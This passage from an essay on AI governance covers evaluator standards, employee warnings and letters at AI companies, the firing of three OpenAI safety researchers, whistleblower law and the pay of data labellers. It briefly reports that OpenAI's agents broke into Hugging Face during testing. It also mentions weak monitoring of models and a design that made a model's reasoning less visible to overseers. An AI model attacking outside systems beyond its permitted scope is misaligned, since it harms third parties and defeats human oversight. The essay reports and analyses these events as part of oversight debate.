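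A common standard would make such differences easier to see. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If all evaluators did so, readers could compare a six-week pilot with a permanent team, and companies would find it harder to favour whichever evaluator asked for the least. But evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily, and it doesn't oblige companies to accept its terms.

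Licensing would be stricter, because a public body would decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer and could withdraw permission from an auditor who misled the public. It would probably not be enough by itself, since Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, and an accredited firm certified the factory in Karachi. Very few organisations can do this work at present, and licensing could do harm if a government used it to exclude critical evaluators or if only large consultancies could afford to meet the requirements.

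Donations can pay for evaluators without making them financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit. But donors can change their priorities, and donations don't give evaluators access to a company. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with a separate body assigning the evaluators, as in Gujarat.

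A legal right of access would help with the problem that Wijk and colleagues described. American transport investigators do not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. If AI developers had to admit investigators after any sufficiently serious incident, the investigators could write a harsh report without losing future access. Employees might speak less frankly to an official than to an invited evaluator, and companies might write less down. Invited evaluators would therefore still be useful for problems that can be found before an accident.

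## Employee voice in AI companies and their supply chains

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report that revealed the exchange. The newspaper had seen the messages, but its claim that no extra security measures followed came from the employees.

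The employees had identified a weakness before any outside investigator arrived, and California later sued over it. Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, one of its executives reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. By then the July attack had made the problem public, so the earlier complaints were probably not enough to cause the change.

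### Google staff and military contracts

Google's employees got a much quicker result in 2018, when the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war, and several resigned. Fortune (2026) recounts that management responded by deciding not to renew the contract. Google then published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

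Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after almost seven years, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university news digest. Two Google executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

Employees tried again to influence their companies in 2026. In February the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from a deal because the company wanted contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that more than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's position. Google and OpenAI employees also signed a joint letter accusing the government of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories were trying to solve the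 same problem of trust between rivals that appears in the models of competition.

In April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse classified military work. According to The Next Web, they argued that Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its models on networks cut off from the internet, so the public would have to rely on trust. Google signed the contract anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

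Several things may explain why the second campaign failed. Keeping the old pledge had become expensive, as the recent military deals were worth up to $200 million each. Project Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, though managers hoped for much more. OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to similar terms, so a refusal would have given the work to a competitor. Staff had less power too, because far fewer signed than in 2018. Some may have been deterred by Google's dismissal of about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with Israel.

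Google withdrew from a separate programme to command drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to another article in The Next Web. The company may have kept some of the restraint it showed in 2018, but outsiders cannot tell whether employees influenced the withdrawal.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's employees can be very powerful when nearly all of them agree. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, which made their threat to leave believable. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors focused on the safety of advanced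 AI lost their seats, so the campaign did not make the company more cautious, at least in its effect on the board.

Six months later, a much smaller group won a change that made criticism easier. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so he could speak freely.

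Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and released the people who had signed them. Both companies could make the change easily, and leaked documents had made the old terms hard to defend. OpenAI's reversal removed one penalty for speaking but left employees' ordinary confidentiality duties in place.

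In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as the "Right to Warn". Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wanted companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
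- create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the letter that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", as quoted in OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. California later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which partly meets one of the letter's demands. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to these changes, because the scandal over the exit agreements had already put the company and legislators under pressure.

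### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of several rival AI companies published a joint letter on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

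The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of them wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. This wording made the letter easier to sign. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and the two companies endorsed it. The letter was therefore more a joint appeal by managers and staff to a third party than a complaint by staff to managers.

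*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count of the letter's signatories as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 people), compared with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's (350) and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's (199).

These figures are a poor substitute for a survey. The staff totals include people in sales and administration, and someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter. Anthropic's employees also knew that their chief executive had signed. In a useful survey, researchers would ask a random sample of employees, anonymously, whether they had seen a broken safety promise, whether they had reported it and what happened next. They would also publish how many people declined to answer. The largest survey of AI researchers, carried out in 2023, had 2,778 respondents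 and a response rate of about 15 per cent, but it covered researchers who had published academic papers, and its questions were mainly about the future of AI.

Executives' language changed soon after the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. In September Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman agreed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The letter may have made it easier for both men to speak, but so may the attack, further incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about the race. OpenAI's pauses in training that summer and autumn are easier to attribute to its own security failures than to the letter. The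 White House Accord of late September contains no mechanism for pacing development.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy that Im allowed to say" so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

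OpenAI's investigation reportedly began after a news article that September described the design of Astra, which improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. The company suspected a leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found the three researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

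OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a company statement referring to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI denies that raising safety concerns or speaking out had anything to do with the firings, but it has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

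The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had not managed to get the IT department to remove her access.

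In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the fired researchers denied being the source of the article about Astra. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

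The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has a legitimate reason to worry about disappearing messages to outsiders, because it can't check afterwards what they contained. OpenAI's fear of spies also had some basis. Later that month, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The company may also have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, but it could have given the three a specific written explanation privately, and they say it did not. Hundreds of colleagues had signed the July letter, so if the three were punished for being outspoken, something besides their public views must have set them apart. That could be their close work with outside evaluators or the rule violations OpenAI alleges.

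In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for taking security concerns to the board, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

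The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning, and protect open discussion with safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. These agreements include some of the clear rules the researchers had also requested on how employees may work with outsiders, though they limit which employees the evaluators can talk to freely.

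On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that the company had not mentioned the two employees' earlier warnings when it answered a previous letter in August. Such a letter can attract attention, but it doesn't oblige a company to reply.

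### Protection when the concern is a risk and not a crime

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but many cover only reports of illegal conduct, and an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking a law.

Suppose an engineer in California discovers that her company switched off a monitor during a risky training run, but nobody has been hurt. She can tell her manager or use an internal hotline, but in most companies the people who wanted the run to finish also decide what happens next. If her job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, California's Senate Bill 53 forbids the company to retaliate. It also requires a large developer to offer an anonymous reporting channel, update her every month on what it is doing about her report, and brief its officers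 and directors every quarter.

If that fails, she can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated Senate Bill 53. The second ground may be easier to establish if the company's published safety framework promised continuous monitoring, because the law requires the company to follow its framework. A specific written promise can therefore protect employees better than a vague one.

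The law no longer protects an employee if she takes the same information to METR or a newspaper. Federal trade-secrets law doesn't help much either, because it protects confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers only when she suspects a violation of law.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Status and main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act | In force since January 2026; omits contractors and most other staff |
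| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force; does not protect a report made only to the press |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
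| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers the Act since August 2026; a lawful danger falls outside it |

The federal bill would fill the largest gap in American whistleblower protection, because it would apply in every state and cover reports of dangers that break no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

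The European rules protect only people who report breaches of the law, but the AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a severe danger could therefore be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has a confidential channel for reports. However, a researcher employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on European law against an American employer.

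Senate Bill 53 might have protected the three OpenAI researchers for concerns they raised internally about monitoring, but probably not for anything they told METR or Greenblatt. If one of them sued and showed that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which includes an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic offered an anonymous way to report violations of the framework's own commitments and promised not to use contracts to stop people from criticising the company on safety. Under both policies, reports go to the company first, so the policies' value depends on whether managers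 respond. OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the dispute over the three dismissals, and the two employees who warned about monitoring had no trouble reaching executives.

### Equity, secrecy and easy exit

A researcher at a leading AI company has far more savings and far better job prospects than a garment worker, but may also have more to lose. Much of the pay comes as shares earned over several years, and a researcher who is dismissed can lose those not yet earned. Because the shares also tie employees' wealth to the company's success, a warning that delays a profitable model just before the company goes public could cost the person who gives it, and every colleague, a great deal of money.

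Confidentiality makes the risk harder to judge. Someone can say in general terms that a company is reckless, but their contract often forbids them to share the evidence that would persuade an outsider. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

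Leaving is comparatively easy for AI researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that several left the start-up Thinking Machines within days of one another in January 2026, with at least one heading to OpenAI. As Hirschman's theory predicts, managers can be more willing to listen to employees who can easily leave, but worried employees can also leave instead of staying to argue. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by May 2024, some of them involuntarily. Only three of the ten people credited in technical and policy roles on a safety grants programme that OpenAI had announced five months earlier were still at the company.

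Some employees also voice concerns by resigning. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. He did not accuse the company of breaking a specific promise, so outsiders had no such claim to check. Such a resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it is much less useful for enforcing a commitment than a detailed report from someone who still works there.

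### Data labellers

Data labellers show AI models which answers are good, which images contain a bicycle and which text is abusive. Many work for contractors or find tasks through online platforms, so the AI company that sets the budget is often not their legal employer. Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments set standards for labellers' pay or working conditions.

In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax for labelling text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered its other costs and that it offered counselling, which workers told TIME was inadequate. Sama marketed itself as an ethical company and held a B Corp certificate, a voluntary mark for companies that meet social and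 environmental standards. It ended its work for OpenAI early and later withdrew from work involving disturbing material. This spared its staff from such content, but some of them lost their jobs.

Organising has had mixed results. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. A union vote doesn't by itself force an American customer to bargain, and the customer can move the work to another contractor or country. Moderators have also sued Meta and Sama, and in 2024 a Kenyan appeal court allowed cases against Meta to proceed. A ruling that the customer shares responsibility for working conditions could matter more than a code of conduct, since the customer controls the price of the work.

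American workers who rate Google's search results and AI answers had more success, though it did not last. In 2019 Google adopted a standard that required its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide benefits. The standard did not cover many raters because they worked part-time for contractors such as Appen. After raters campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union, Appen raised their pay in January 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. A year later Google announced it was ending its contract with Appen, and in April 2024 it dropped the $15 standard.

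Google may have ended its contract with Appen for reasons unrelated to pay, so the loss of the contract doesn't prove retaliation. Reuters linked the end of the pay standard to a labour dispute over whether Google was a joint employer of contract staff. If setting minimum pay makes a company look like an employer, and so obliges it to bargain with a union, the company has a reason to abandon the standard.

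Some AI developers have adopted better standards for buying data labelling. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, published guidance that recommends fair pay, clear instructions and a way for workers to raise problems. Google DeepMind has described how it applied the guidance. These are mostly outcome standards, which are easier for a buyer to check. Nobody can tell how many labellers the standards have helped without independent measurements from before and after their adoption. The factory studies suggest that pay rules and complaint procedures will do little for labellers' right to organise unless AI companies also stop moving work away from contractors whose staff demand more.
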